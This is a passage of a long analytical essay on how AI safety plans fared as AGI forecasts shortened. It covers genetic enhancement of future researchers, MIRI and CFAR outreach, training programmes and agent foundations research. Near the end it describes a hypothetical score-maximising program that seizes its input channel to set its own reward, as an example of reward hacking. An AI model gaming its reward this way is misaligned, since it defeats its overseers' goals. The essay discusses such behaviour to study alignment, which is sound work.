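Editing needs more knowledge than selection does. A score can rely on a variant that has no effect itself but lies close to one that does, because parents usually pass the two on together. Editing only the variant with no effect would achieve nothing. Intelligence also depends on thousands of variants, whereas the most celebrated gene-editing treatment so far, given to a baby in Pennsylvania in 2025, changed two DNA base pairs in his liver cells. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by a start-up founder, sets out a technical plan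 for making many heritable edits. One possible method is to edit the stem cells that produce sperm. But a commenter on *methods for strong human germline engineering*, Benson-Tilsen's survey of the options, warns that a stem cell altered to outgrow its healthy neighbours would be rather like a cancer.

Nobody knows whether so many small gains would add up. One critic compares intelligence genes to settings on a machine. If a setting is slightly too low, one variant that turns it up will help, but a hundred may turn it up too far. Benson-Tilsen, who left alignment research to work on these methods, replies that genetic data from living people is already enough to make a world-class intellect likely. He expects developers to stop after a few standard deviations, because pushing any trait too far is dangerous. His reply is convincing for levels of intelligence that some people have reached,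 but much less so for the team with IQs of 200 in Dai's example, since almost nobody has ever been that intelligent.

### From the laboratory to an adult researcher

Genetic enhancement would have to go through four stages in sequence before it could affect AGI. The table gives a fast and a slow case.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a strong method | 5 years | 20 years |
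| Selecting embryos, then pregnancy | 1 year | 4 years |
| Growing up and training | 20 years | 25 years |
| Research on alignment | 10 years | 10 years |
| Total | 36 years | 59 years |

The fast case for the first stage comes from Benson-Tilsen, who thinks scientists could have a strong method in five to ten years with $200 million to $1 billion. The slow case follows *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which warned that iterated selection might not be feasible for decades, and also allows three years for repeated rounds of selection. Ten years for the research is a guess and probably too short. It would meet even Muehlhauser's lowest estimate only if the new researchers worked five times as fast as he assumed.

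A project that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between about 2062 and 2085. According to Scott Alexander's forecast, the chance that AGI takes until 2062 is well below one in four, and the expert panel's median of 2050 implies a chance below one half. In 2023 Benson-Tilsen gave a median of about 2075, which would give a project that finished in 2062 a better than even chance of finishing before AGI. More money or better AI tools could shorten the first stage, but even if a strong method existed today, the other stages would take until about 2057.

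Regulators could slow the plan further. One critic expects that a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before anyone allowed larger changes, and estimates a total of about fifty years, which the critic admits is a wild guess. Benson-Tilsen thinks such trials are probably unnecessary, because natural genetic differences already show what the variants do. But those differences don't show whether people born through the new laboratory procedures become healthy adults, and regulators may still want to see that first.

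### The revival

Nobody carried out Dai's plan when he proposed it. Around that time, a LessWrong reader wrote that some organisation should plan how to use uploading or enhanced intelligence for safe AI. This did not yet look like a top priority to the reader, who expected it to become one in another twenty years, when it might be too late for some of the important steps. If a well-funded project had begun in 2011 and kept to the fast schedule, its oldest children would now be about nine.

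Benson-Tilsen took up the idea again after seven years at MIRI. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he concluded he was not smart enough to work out how to make AI safe, and did not think anybody else was either. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote reprogenetics, the techniques that let parents select or edit the genomes of their future children. His reason is close to Dai's threshold argument, but he reached it after trying to solve the problem himself.

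In his 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to help, he concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. He continues because he thinks that confident short timelines are mistaken and that the work is worthwhile even for people who hold them. This makes it a defended plan by the standard set out earlier. The *FAQ* is openly one-sided, as it collects arguments for the work and leaves out the ways it might increase risk.

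One of his arguments is that almost nobody works on human intelligence amplification. He asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person in AI safety, the 300th in AI regulation or the third in this field. He thinks that people who each sensibly choose the most urgent cause can collectively neglect a promising one almost entirely. He may well be right that the third person achieves more than the 3,000th, but children with amplified intelligence would still take just as long to grow up.

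He also argues that a halt to AI development only postpones the danger unless people use it to prepare a lasting solution. Governments could not prevent AGI forever, partly because some of the research needs only ideas and ordinary computers. A generation of brilliant people might solve alignment, find a way to maintain the ban, or develop still stronger enhancement. For someone relying on a single long-term solution, he says, getting it a year earlier is as valuable as extending the halt by a year. That is true if there is only one solution, but a longer halt would also help every other plan, while faster progress in genetics would mainly help this one.

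He calculates that even for someone who gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, a solution in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce existential risk by about one percentage point. That would be a large benefit if one small project could achieve it. But the calculation assumes that the solution works when it arrives, and the figure is for saving a whole decade. A project that saved one year would achieve roughly a tenth as much, or a little more.

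Finally, he suggests that a credible way to get more human genius might weaken the case for building AGI, which its makers justify by promising cures and abundance. He doubts the effect would be large, because many developers want money, power or status and would find another justification.

### Are adult methods faster?

Making adults more intelligent would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Bostrom considered brain implants in *Superintelligence* and found them unpromising. According to the summary in *SRG 4*, he thought that surgery carries substantial health risks, that eyes and ears are already hard to improve on as channels for information, and that the brain probably has other bottlenecks. People also could not download knowledge from one another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

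Benson-Tilsen adds that researchers do not know which change to an adult brain would make it much more intelligent, so they would have to experiment. Geneticists can learn from very large numbers of people who already exist, but a researcher testing a new brain treatment may wait a year for one result, and volunteers who take repeated intelligence tests improve with practice. Animals are little help except for checking safety, because researchers cannot learn much about human intelligence from any test of animal intelligence.

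Adult brains are also less adaptable. They have lost many of the connections that children have, and the developmental processes that help a growing brain adjust to a genetic change have stopped. The skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver drugs, cells or electrodes throughout the brain. Adult enhancement also has less commercial demand, while millions of families already use IVF. He therefore expects it to need a long series of experiments, perhaps lasting decades.

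These are good reasons to doubt that adult methods will work, but they are weaker evidence that a successful method would be slow. In the fast case above, genetics takes 26 years to produce an adult researcher. In that time, researchers could run eight successive three-year experiments on adults, and anyone they helped could start work much sooner. Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this. He says he would probably leave reprogenetics to join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project if there were one. Without one, he prefers a slow method he expects to work over a possibly faster one that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

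### Would smarter people make AI safer?

A more intelligent population would also contain more people able to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be both impractical and wrong to prevent this by restricting access to enhancement. He wants it to be available to everyone, so Muehlhauser's worry about faster science applies in full.

Benson-Tilsen has himself listed reasons to fear that raising human intelligence could speed up AI development. Very clever people may be drawn to AI because it is technical, ambitious and full of puzzles. Some would do exploratory research that needs no data centre, and governments would struggle to detect or even define such work. Regulation might benefit less than AI research from added intelligence, since it depends largely on persuading people. A moderate gain across the population would be especially worrying, because many fairly clever people can speed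 up AI development, while alignment mainly needs a few exceptional ones.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he explains why he still expects human intelligence amplification (HIA) to reduce the danger. He asks whether making people less intelligent would make the world safer. If it would not, he argues, then making them more intelligent could do harm only if today's level happened to be the safest, which is unlikely. He admits that this is not a proof. It overlooks the possibility, which Dai assumes, that risk first rises with intelligence and then falls. In that case, a small loss of intelligence could make the world safer and a small gain could make it more dangerous, but a very large gain could make it safer again.

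His better argument is that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones, just as surgery takes more knowledge than merely cutting someone with a knife. Developers can also keep trying to build AGI until something works, while the people trying to make it safe may get only one attempt and so must understand the problem in advance. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps AGI development. He adds that more intelligent leaders of AI projects would see the danger more easily, and that few of them want to die.

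A commenter on the reasons for worry doubted that smarter people would respond this way. The commenter estimated that several million people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none work on AI risk. Ten years earlier, the explanation could have been that they had never thought about the subject, but by the time of the comment that was hard to believe. The commenter thought it more likely that intelligence does little to make people act wisely on large risks.

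Benson-Tilsen replies that such wisdom probably needs high intelligence together with other traits that nobody can yet measure. If so, parents cannot select for those traits, but a large enough generation would include some people who had them by chance. If one person in a thousand had these traits, 50,000 enhanced children would include about fifty such people and 49,950 others, many of whom might choose to build AI. Whether the fifty could prevent a disaster would depend on how much a few people can do, and raising everyone's IQ does not change that.

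AI might also have taken over much of the children's intended work by the time they grew up. By autumn 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Somebody would still have to decide which problems matter for safety and whether to trust the AI's answers. Enhanced people might do that well, but it depends more on the judgement Muehlhauser thought was missing than on what IQ tests measure.

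### Bans, consent and motives

The law is another obstacle. Mother Jones reports that Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and China all prohibit editing embryos to make babies. Many places also restrict choosing between unedited embryos. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) lists Australia, the United Kingdom, Italy, Switzerland and France among the countries that allow embryo selection only to avoid disease. Parents there could not legally choose an embryo for its predicted IQ.

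The bans on editing embryos exist partly because the changes pass to later generations and nobody can reliably predict their effects. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Selecting embryos for one trait can also unintentionally change another, because the same genes may influence both.

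Attitudes to research on disease are shifting somewhat. In 2025 China issued rules that could allow the alteration of human reproductive cells under state oversight. That year an American start-up called Preventive began with $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes another start-up, Origin Genomics, which is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes. But Bootstrap Bio, whose founders openly hoped to raise intelligence so that people could control AI, closed for lack of money. Preventive's funding is less than a sixth of the lowest sum in Benson-Tilsen's estimate.

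He expects medical research to develop much of the needed technology, because the same techniques can reduce disease or raise intelligence, depending on which genes are chosen. This overlap makes critics distrust the companies involved. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, thinks their real purpose is "baby improvement" and their talk of genetic disease is deceptive. American law bars federal funding for embryo-editing research, so private investors decide its direction. Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technologies, doesn't trust the companies' stated aims, because she thinks powerful people with a lot of money are ultimately interested in intelligence.

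Benson-Tilsen rejects the comparison with eugenics, in which governments or experts decided which traits were good. He wants parents to decide and clinics to be obliged not to pressure them, and he supports research to make polygenic scores work equally well for people of every ancestry. Opponents answer that earlier reformers also had good intentions and promised more than the science could deliver. The New Atlantis complains more broadly that ethicists and scientists raise questions about such technologies without seriously considering that stopping might be right. When Mother Jones asked Benson-Tilsen what would prevent billionaire investors from taking over the technology for their own ends, he said it was an interesting question that he had not thought about much.

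## What became of plans that began with outreach and community building?

Muehlhauser thought safety research lacked rationality and philosophical skill more than raw intelligence. If adults can learn those, a plan to teach or persuade them doesn't have to wait for children to grow up. Between 2006 and 2020, planners tried three versions of this idea. MIRI built a community of careful thinkers, several groups tried to win over AI researchers, and funders paid students to train for safety work. These efforts typically took two to ten years to show results, soon enough for the people they reached early. As forecast timelines shortened, most of the organisations chose smaller audiences or quicker courses. Critics say the outreach also helped start the companies that are now building AGI.

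### Clearer thinkers first

MIRI had trouble finding people from the start. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky told a mailing list in April 2003 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to write a book on rationality. He had found that the case for working on AI meant little to people who lacked certain basic ideas. One is that people's feelings barely change with the size of a problem, so 200,000 deaths seem hardly worse than 2,000, and the charity with the most touching appeal tends to get the donations. By April 2009 he had explained these ideas in the Sequences, a long series of blog posts that became LessWrong's first material.

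For the plan to work, a reader had to find the posts, absorb them, apply them to AI, learn the necessary mathematics and join a research group. MIRI also reached people in other ways. Its Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology, first took place at Stanford in May 2006. In 2009 it began a programme for visiting fellows, many of whom had discovered it through LessWrong. The next year Yudkowsky began publishing a novel online, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and several of MIRI's larger donors first heard of the institute through it.

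The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, reported in its *Strategic Plan* (2011) that the Singularity Summit was attracting about 1,000 people a year and LessWrong more than 100,000 visitors a month. The institute wanted a larger community of critical thinkers so that it could recruit staff, carry out projects and raise money. It also planned to look for researchers at universities and mathematics olympiads.

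MIRI then handed most of this work to other organisations. It had run two rationality courses in 2011, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate organisation, took over the teaching. Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012. MIRI (2013) said it was cutting its public outreach because it was not clear that more would add much, and because FHI and a new centre at Cambridge had the prestige of elite universities. MIRI also expected mathematics to attract able people more easily than essays on strategy. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it. Muehlhauser thought that MIRI had done enough movement-building to make research its main activity, and shorter forecasts played no part in the decision.

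Measured by MIRI's staff, the community had achieved little by the end of 2013. Seven years after the first posts, MIRI had five full-time employees, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. But it now had people to invite to its workshops. Muehlhauser reported in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that 35 researchers attended its five workshops that year. MIRI had received 227 serious applications, had so far judged 60 promising, and had brought 23 of those applicants to a workshop. About half of the 23 were people it had barely known before. It expected to hire two participants in early 2014, roughly eight years after its outreach began in earnest. Muehlhauser was less satisfied with the mix of people, since almost all were under 30 and only three held faculty posts. The workshops had also led to less independent research than he had hoped.

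MIRI's ideas also reached people who would later have money to give. In 2010 the charity evaluator GiveWell received several requests for its opinion of MIRI. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) drew its understanding of the issue only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with MIRI's president. Two years later GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, explained at length why it would not recommend MIRI. But Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and another $1.25 million in 2017, according to MIRI.

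The table follows four early contacts whose dates are on record.

| Who | Early contact | Later result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Used MIRI's online list of mathematics courses to prepare for a workshop in 2013 | Became head of MIRI in 2015 | 2 |
| Abram Demski | Attended a MIRI workshop in 2013 | Joined MIRI's research staff in 2017 | 4 |
| Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic | Took part in a call about MIRI's work in 2011 | Co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 | 5 |
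| GiveWell | Wrote about MIRI in 2010 | Its offshoot paid MIRI $1.25 million in 2017 | 7 |

The table lists only successes. Nobody recorded the many readers who did nothing further, so it is better evidence of how long the process took than of how often it worked. Soares was the quickest because he was already a software engineer at Google and needed only some extra mathematics. Amodei took an interest in the problem without accepting MIRI's account of it. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, he doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because its makers could not see exactly how its neural networks classified things.

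It is also unclear whether learning to think better had much to do with these results. Many clever people first heard about the problem through LessWrong, and some of them might have taken it up after reading a single good article instead. Separating the two effects would have required comparing people who learned the reasoning skills with similar people who learned only about AI.

### CFAR narrows its aim

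CFAR at first presented itself as neutral between causes and taught anyone who wanted to reason better. In December 2016 it announced that it would concentrate on AI safety, and argued that progress depended more on how well people thought together than on how many endorsed the cause (CFAR 2016). It planned to focus on AI researchers and graduate students who cared about safety, effective altruists choosing careers, and people eager to make rationality work in subjects as confusing as AI safety.

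CFAR's slogan for this was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". A Brier score measures how far someone's stated probabilities were from what actually happened, so lower scores are better. CFAR meant that it would improve people's judgement and leave others to spread the message.

Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, described the change at CFAR as a partial turn to AI safety. Salamon, who had helped found CFAR, did not see it as a switch from one cause to another. She answered that CFAR should pursue rationality for its own sake, and do so "for the sake of existential risk", but admitted that she had not yet worked out how to say this clearly.

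Several supporters objected. One feared that CFAR would now press people to accept that AI safety was important, when the point of the training was to let them work that out for themselves. A former participant who doubted MIRI's ideas had been willing to attend a workshop partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. CFAR kept running public workshops because it wanted to preserve an independent community and needed the income.

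CFAR revised its plan, keeping its aim but changing whom it taught. The reason it gave concerned the quality of people's thinking, not when AGI would arrive. But teaching people who already work on AI does shorten the time between a workshop and useful research. The skills themselves proved hard to develop, and in 2022 Salamon wrote about why CFAR had not got further towards an effective art of rationality.

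### Researchers before the public

MIRI did not originally expect to convert the people who would build AGI. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of making "a random AGI project 30 years from now" safe by giving it a set of results, because he thought the developers would have to work with great care from the beginning. He was therefore gathering people to do research, and did not expect them to influence anyone else.

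Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who took part in the conversation, saw a trade-off between outreach and technical work. The technical problem is easiest if developers are willing to build safety in from the start, but getting them to do so takes much more outreach. If researchers do more technical work in advance, developers can add safety later. Steinhardt's point implies that people who share Yudkowsky's view must persuade developers before they choose a design, which could be years before AGI is finished.

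Other organisations took on outreach. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most of it to FHI, the Cambridge centre, the new Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared that summer and gave academics a book-length version of arguments that had mostly circulated on blogs. Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned publicly about AI the same year.

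In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought about 80 people to Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows that the organisers gave leading AI researchers a large part in running the event. The scientific committee included DeepMind's three founders, along with Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The programme opened with talks on law, economics and the long-term future of AI. The organisers saved the most contentious session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", for the second afternoon, when Bostrom and Musk spoke and Yudkowsky sat on the panel.

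The participants in the Puerto Rico meeting produced an open letter and a list of research priorities. The Future of Life Institute recalled that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before then. Within months of the meeting, the main scientific society for AI held its first workshop on safety and ethics, and two major conferences planned their first sessions on the subject. Soares wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that some people would come to see Puerto Rico as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment.

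"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" followed in 2016 and described safety as a set of practical problems in machine learning. It came out two years after *Superintelligence*, while recruiting staff for MIRI through LessWrong had taken much longer. The people in Puerto Rico already had the skills and the jobs, so they only had to change what they worked on. The slower plan may have helped too, since three of the paper's six authors, Amodei, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had been discussing these questions with MIRI for years.

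### Why not tell everyone?

The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference barred reporters and forbade participants to repeat one another's remarks without permission. They wanted researchers to speak candidly, which is harder when newspapers might quote their strangest statements.

Muehlhauser had a related worry about explaining strategy in public. The arguments for AI risk build on one another, so someone who hears the last one first may think the speaker is mad. If that person is a future colleague or donor, later explanations may not undo the bad impression. He also expected to learn more from talking to two well-informed people for an hour each than from spending four hours writing up his thinking for casual readers.

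CFAR's complaint about "spreadable" viewpoints suggests another drawback of outreach. People who adopt a slogan without the reasoning behind it may support work that sounds safe but achieves nothing, and having many such people can make the few projects that would help harder to notice. Publicity might also interest people in building AGI. MIRI had a similar concern and kept more of its research private from 2017, in case publishing it brought AGI slightly nearer.

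Each of these arguments depends partly on how far away AGI is. A movement that expects AGI in forty years can spend ten of them improving its case before it approaches the public, but if AGI is ten years away, waiting for a better moment may mean never approaching the public.

When MIRI addressed the public in 2023, the response was better than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. In 2015 the planners had no ChatGPT to point to, and an article about machines that might one day talk would probably have found fewer readers. The 2023 response is therefore weak evidence that they had been too timid. It is fair to make the smaller criticism that the cautious planners could have tested public reactions cheaply and mostly didn't.

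Private persuasion had mixed results as well. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, with hundreds of scientists, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yet The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. These positions are compatible, since a risk may deserve priority without being imminent. But planners who needed AI researchers to agree that time was short had not yet persuaded most of them.

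### Fewer newcomers, closer friends

When MIRI shortened its timelines in 2017, it changed both its research priorities and whom it tried to reach. It argued in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that if AGI comes soon, fewer important new organisations will enter the field beforehand, and those already in it will have more influence. MIRI therefore focused on leading AI groups, especially OpenAI and DeepMind; safety researchers, especially at FHI; and funders, especially Open Philanthropy. It wanted to compare basic assumptions with them, such as what an AGI project should aim for and why alignment might need several years of heavy investment.

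The arithmetic supports this reasoning. Of the two forecasters discussed earlier, one gives AGI a 1 per cent chance of arriving each year and the other gives it 7 per cent. Suppose a newcomer needs eight years from first contact to make a difference, while an existing laboratory can act on advice within two. The first forecaster sees a 92 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive before the newcomer can make a difference, and a 98 per cent chance for the laboratory, so the delay hardly affects the choice. For the second forecaster, the chances are 56 and 86 per cent. If he once thought the two kinds of outreach equally valuable, he should now clearly prefer the laboratory.

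This is the clearest case before 2020 of outreach being changed because time seemed short, since MIRI gave that reason itself. It was not the only reason, as MIRI had already cut back its outreach to AI researchers in general in 2016, when "Concrete Problems" appeared, and spent the time working more closely with researchers it knew at the big laboratories. The change was also incomplete. In 2017 MIRI still published a book by Yudkowsky on why institutions fail, received coverage in *Vanity Fair* and *Wired*, and put speakers on conference panels.

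The forecast about newcomers was half right. Two companies that became important developers, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, did not exist in 2017. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, one of the laboratories on MIRI's list, and Musk had spoken in Puerto Rico. Someone who got to know the existing players in 2017 would have met many of the people who later ran the new companies. For those relationships to be useful, staying in touch with individuals as they moved mattered more than guessing which organisations would become important.

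### Ten years of training, or ten weeks

Universities offered the slowest route into the field. A student who first hears about AI risk at twenty may need two years to finish a degree, five or six for a doctorate and a few more before leading a project, about ten years in all. A planner who shared Cotra's 2020 median estimate of about 2050 for transformative AI could easily accept that delay.

Two organisations did a lot to encourage this route. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has since 2016 ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem, and often suggested a doctorate in machine learning to people who wanted to work on them. In 2018 Open Philanthropy began a fellowship that supported doctoral students in AI for up to five years, starting with a class of seven. FHI also ran shorter internships in AI safety and machine learning, according to its *FHI Annual Review 2016*,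 and MIRI and CFAR held a summer programme together.

A doctorate was quick enough for people who started early. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2018 finished in 2023, the year of GPT-4, while one who began in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031. Scott Alexander's forecast implies a somewhat better than even chance that AGI will arrive after 2031. If the AI 2027 group is right, an AI company will prefer AI researchers to the best human ones before the student's second year is over. Doctoral students publish research during their studies, so the years would not be wasted, but the student would get little chance to use the independence that a doctorate is supposed to give.

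Short programmes remove most of the delay by choosing people who already have the technical skills. The best known is MATS, which began in late 2021 and pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for about ten weeks. Someone who can write machine learning code may finish a first safety paper within a year of hearing about the field. MIRI had tried a limited version of this in 2017. Its newer projects had room for more engineers and mathematicians, and it somewhat relaxed its requirement that their research instincts match its own. It trained software engineers over a summer and hired one of them.

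Training researchers quickly may limit the kind of research they learn to do. In ten weeks a participant can learn to extend a mentor's project but will rarely find a new way of looking at the problem. Short programmes are a very efficient way to train researchers if alignment mainly needs more experiments on existing models, but if it needs new concepts, they may produce many researchers with the wrong skills. MATS reports that about four-fifths of its alumni went on to work in AI safety. That is a high proportion for any training course, but it doesn't show which kind of research the field needed.

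### 80,000 Hours bets on 2030

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It gave three main reasons in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). AGI by 2030 now seemed plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms for AGI were not yet settled, so people could still influence them. And the charity was well placed to help more people do that while there was time.

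The charity planned to work faster, do more headhunting for particular jobs, and make more videos and podcasts about AI. It advised readers to check whether their plans matched their timelines, and to consider work that would produce results sooner. It kept its old articles online but nearly stopped investigating careers outside AI. It still covered subjects such as engineered pandemics where AI made them more dangerous.

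80,000 Hours admitted that other causes would suffer and that it was "taking a bet". It also planned to do less to build the wider effective altruism community, and invited others to start organisations to fill the gap.

Some readers wanted to know how the charity would recognise that it had lost the bet. A commenter, untanglerfish, proposed that it promise in advance to return to its broader work if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. The charity had said only that it would identify warning signs and that its threshold for changing course would be fairly high. A public promise would have been better, because an organisation that has hired AI specialists and built an audience interested in AI will find reasons to continue, whatever happens to the forecasts.

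Others feared that the charity's reputation would suffer if AI stalled at an impressive but manageable level. That would be a real loss, since people who had trusted its advice might have left good careers in global health for nothing. The charity could recover from this over several years, but if AGI arrived by 2030 and it had kept dividing its attention, it would have no chance to correct the mistake. Events since then have supported the bet, as the AI 2027 group's forecast timelines were shorter in November 2026 than at any time since it published its scenario.

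A less obvious weakness is that many of these projects relied on one funder. According to the encyclopaedia entry *80,000 Hours*, the charity had received more than $20 million by 2025 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same funder paid for the doctoral fellowships and was a major donor to MIRI. If it misjudges when AGI will come, both long and short training programmes may suffer.

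### How far did the field grow?

In 2011 MIRI described itself as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. In 2025 the researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. Benson-Tilsen's remark about being the 3,000th person in the field implies a larger number. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about whether someone at an AI company who makes a chatbot more reliable is working on safety.

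Funding also grew, though unevenly. MIRI raised $1.58 million in 2015, $2.29 million in 2016 and $5.85 million in 2017. About 42 per cent of the 2017 total was cryptocurrency, much of it from people who had become rich in that year's boom. The community had connected MIRI with such people but could not have planned for the boom.

It is hard to say how much of this growth came from outreach, because many people would have started to worry about AI after ChatGPT even if they had never heard of LessWrong. The early plans deserve credit mainly for the researchers and funders who were already in place when ChatGPT was released, since nobody could have trained them in the few months that followed.

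### Did outreach help to build AGI?

The most serious criticism of these plans is that they led some ambitious listeners to try to build AGI. To explain why AGI was dangerous, planners had to argue that it was possible and would be immensely powerful.

There is evidence that outreach helped both of the first big AGI companies get started. DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel, then MIRI's most important donor, around the time of the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel became one of their first investors. Musk and Ilya Sutskever attended the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 and helped found OpenAI that December. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* lists the conference and OpenAI's founding as signs that AI safety was becoming mainstream. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested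 many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman was partly teasing a critic of his company. Outreach did not create the ambition in either case, since Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and Sutskever was already one of the world's leading deep learning researchers. Outreach more plausibly affected how soon they found money and partners.

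Training programmes face the same criticism. Noam Brown, who was in Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows, later helped OpenAI develop models that reason at length before they answer, one of the largest recent advances in capability. He was already an outstanding AI researcher and would probably have done similar work without the fellowship. 80,000 Hours itself warns that someone working at an AI company can do a lot of accidental harm.

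Defenders reply that AGI was coming anyway, because cheaper computing and the success of deep learning after 2012 would have attracted investors whether or not anyone had written about the dangers. They think outreach had more effect on who would build AGI than on when, and that it was better for those people to have at least heard the arguments. OpenAI and DeepMind had safety researchers within a year or two of the Puerto Rico conference, and the heads of both companies later signed the statement on extinction. Critics answer that both companies kept racing to build AGI afterward.

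Even a small acceleration would mean losing a lot of safety research, because a growing field does much of its work in its last years. If the amount of safety research increases by a quarter each year, about a fifth of the total is done in the final year before AGI. Outreach that brought AGI one year nearer would therefore have to increase the total by 25 per cent to make up for the loss. Outreach probably increased the total by more than that, since these plans had reached almost everyone in the early field. If it brought AGI five years nearer, it would have had to triple the total, and it is much less certain that it did.

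The people who began the outreach do not share the calculation's assumption that every year of research is equally useful. In its 2024 update, MIRI described most work in the field as unrelated to the central difficulties of alignment. On that view, no number of additional researchers would have made up for lost time. Researchers who expect to learn about alignment mainly from capable systems see the same history more favourably, because many of the people who joined the laboratories through outreach now work with the most capable systems.

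## What happened to foundational alignment research as the expected time shrank?

MIRI did much of its early outreach to find people who could work out how a trustworthy AI should reason. From 2013, its main project was developing a theory of this, which it came to call agent foundations. When AGI began to look closer in 2017, MIRI moved much of its effort to a new programme that it hoped would advance faster, but it abandoned that programme in 2020. Work on agent foundations continued, but in 2024 MIRI parted with the team because MIRI's leaders no longer expected important results in time. The case for continuing the work now depends on AGI coming late, a halt to AI development, or AI doing much of the mathematics.

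### Theory before design

In 2013 MIRI divided the open questions about Friendly AI into "philosophy problems", which nobody could yet state precisely, and "math problems", which mathematicians could start on at once. It hoped to turn all the philosophy problems into math problems eventually, as Claude Shannon had done in 1948 when he made the vague idea of information measurable. A workshop with four participants in November 2012 had already produced a new kind of probabilistic logic, and each further workshop would cost only about $5,000. MIRI published roughly as much research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined.

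The main argument for theory was that testing alone could not show that a very capable system was safe. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrated this with an experiment from 2002, in which an evolutionary program had to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this trick unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves.

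Soares and Fallenstein expected a smarter-than-human system to find far stranger shortcuts. They wanted its designers to know exactly what problem it was solving and why its methods should solve that problem. Researchers couldn't explain why a particular system works until somebody designed one, but they could start defining the problem immediately.

To find suitable questions, MIRI (2015) asked what researchers would still be unable to do if the task were much easier. For example, even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody knew how to write a program with the very simple goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. Researchers did know how to write an impossibly slow program that maximises a score arriving through an input channel, by trying every theory of where the score comes from. But that program would get the highest score by seizing the channel and setting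 the score itself. A program that maximised real diamond would have to identify carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep identifying them after it learned that atoms are made of smaller particles.

MIRI compared this with chess. In 1950 Shannon explained how a computer with enough time could play perfectly by searching every possible line of play. No computer has that much time, but practical chess programs approximate his method, and it is hard to see how anyone could have written them without it. MIRI counted forty-six years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion.

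In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) thought Friendly AI would most likely fail because of its "serial research depth", the number of insights that must follow one another. In his view, builders of unfriendly AI could divide up their work more easily and use computing power to make up for gaps in understanding. Like Muehlhauser, he therefore thought slower economic growth might be good news, and he wished for a deadline of 2055 rather than 2035. Paul Christiano appears to reject the idea that safety research is harder to divide up, in an interview cited in a reply to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*

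Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that smarter-than-human AI was "likely to be decades away". They expected theory to make safe design easier whether such AI came in ten years or a hundred. That is true of a finished theory, but MIRI's own example, Shannon's theory, took forty-six years to reach practice. At that pace, a theory completed in 2016 would have reached practice in 2062. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AGI even odds by 2061, so the plan seemed to have about an even chance of succeeding in time. If AGI has a 7 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance of having forty-six years is below 4 per cent.

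### How to bet on a theorem

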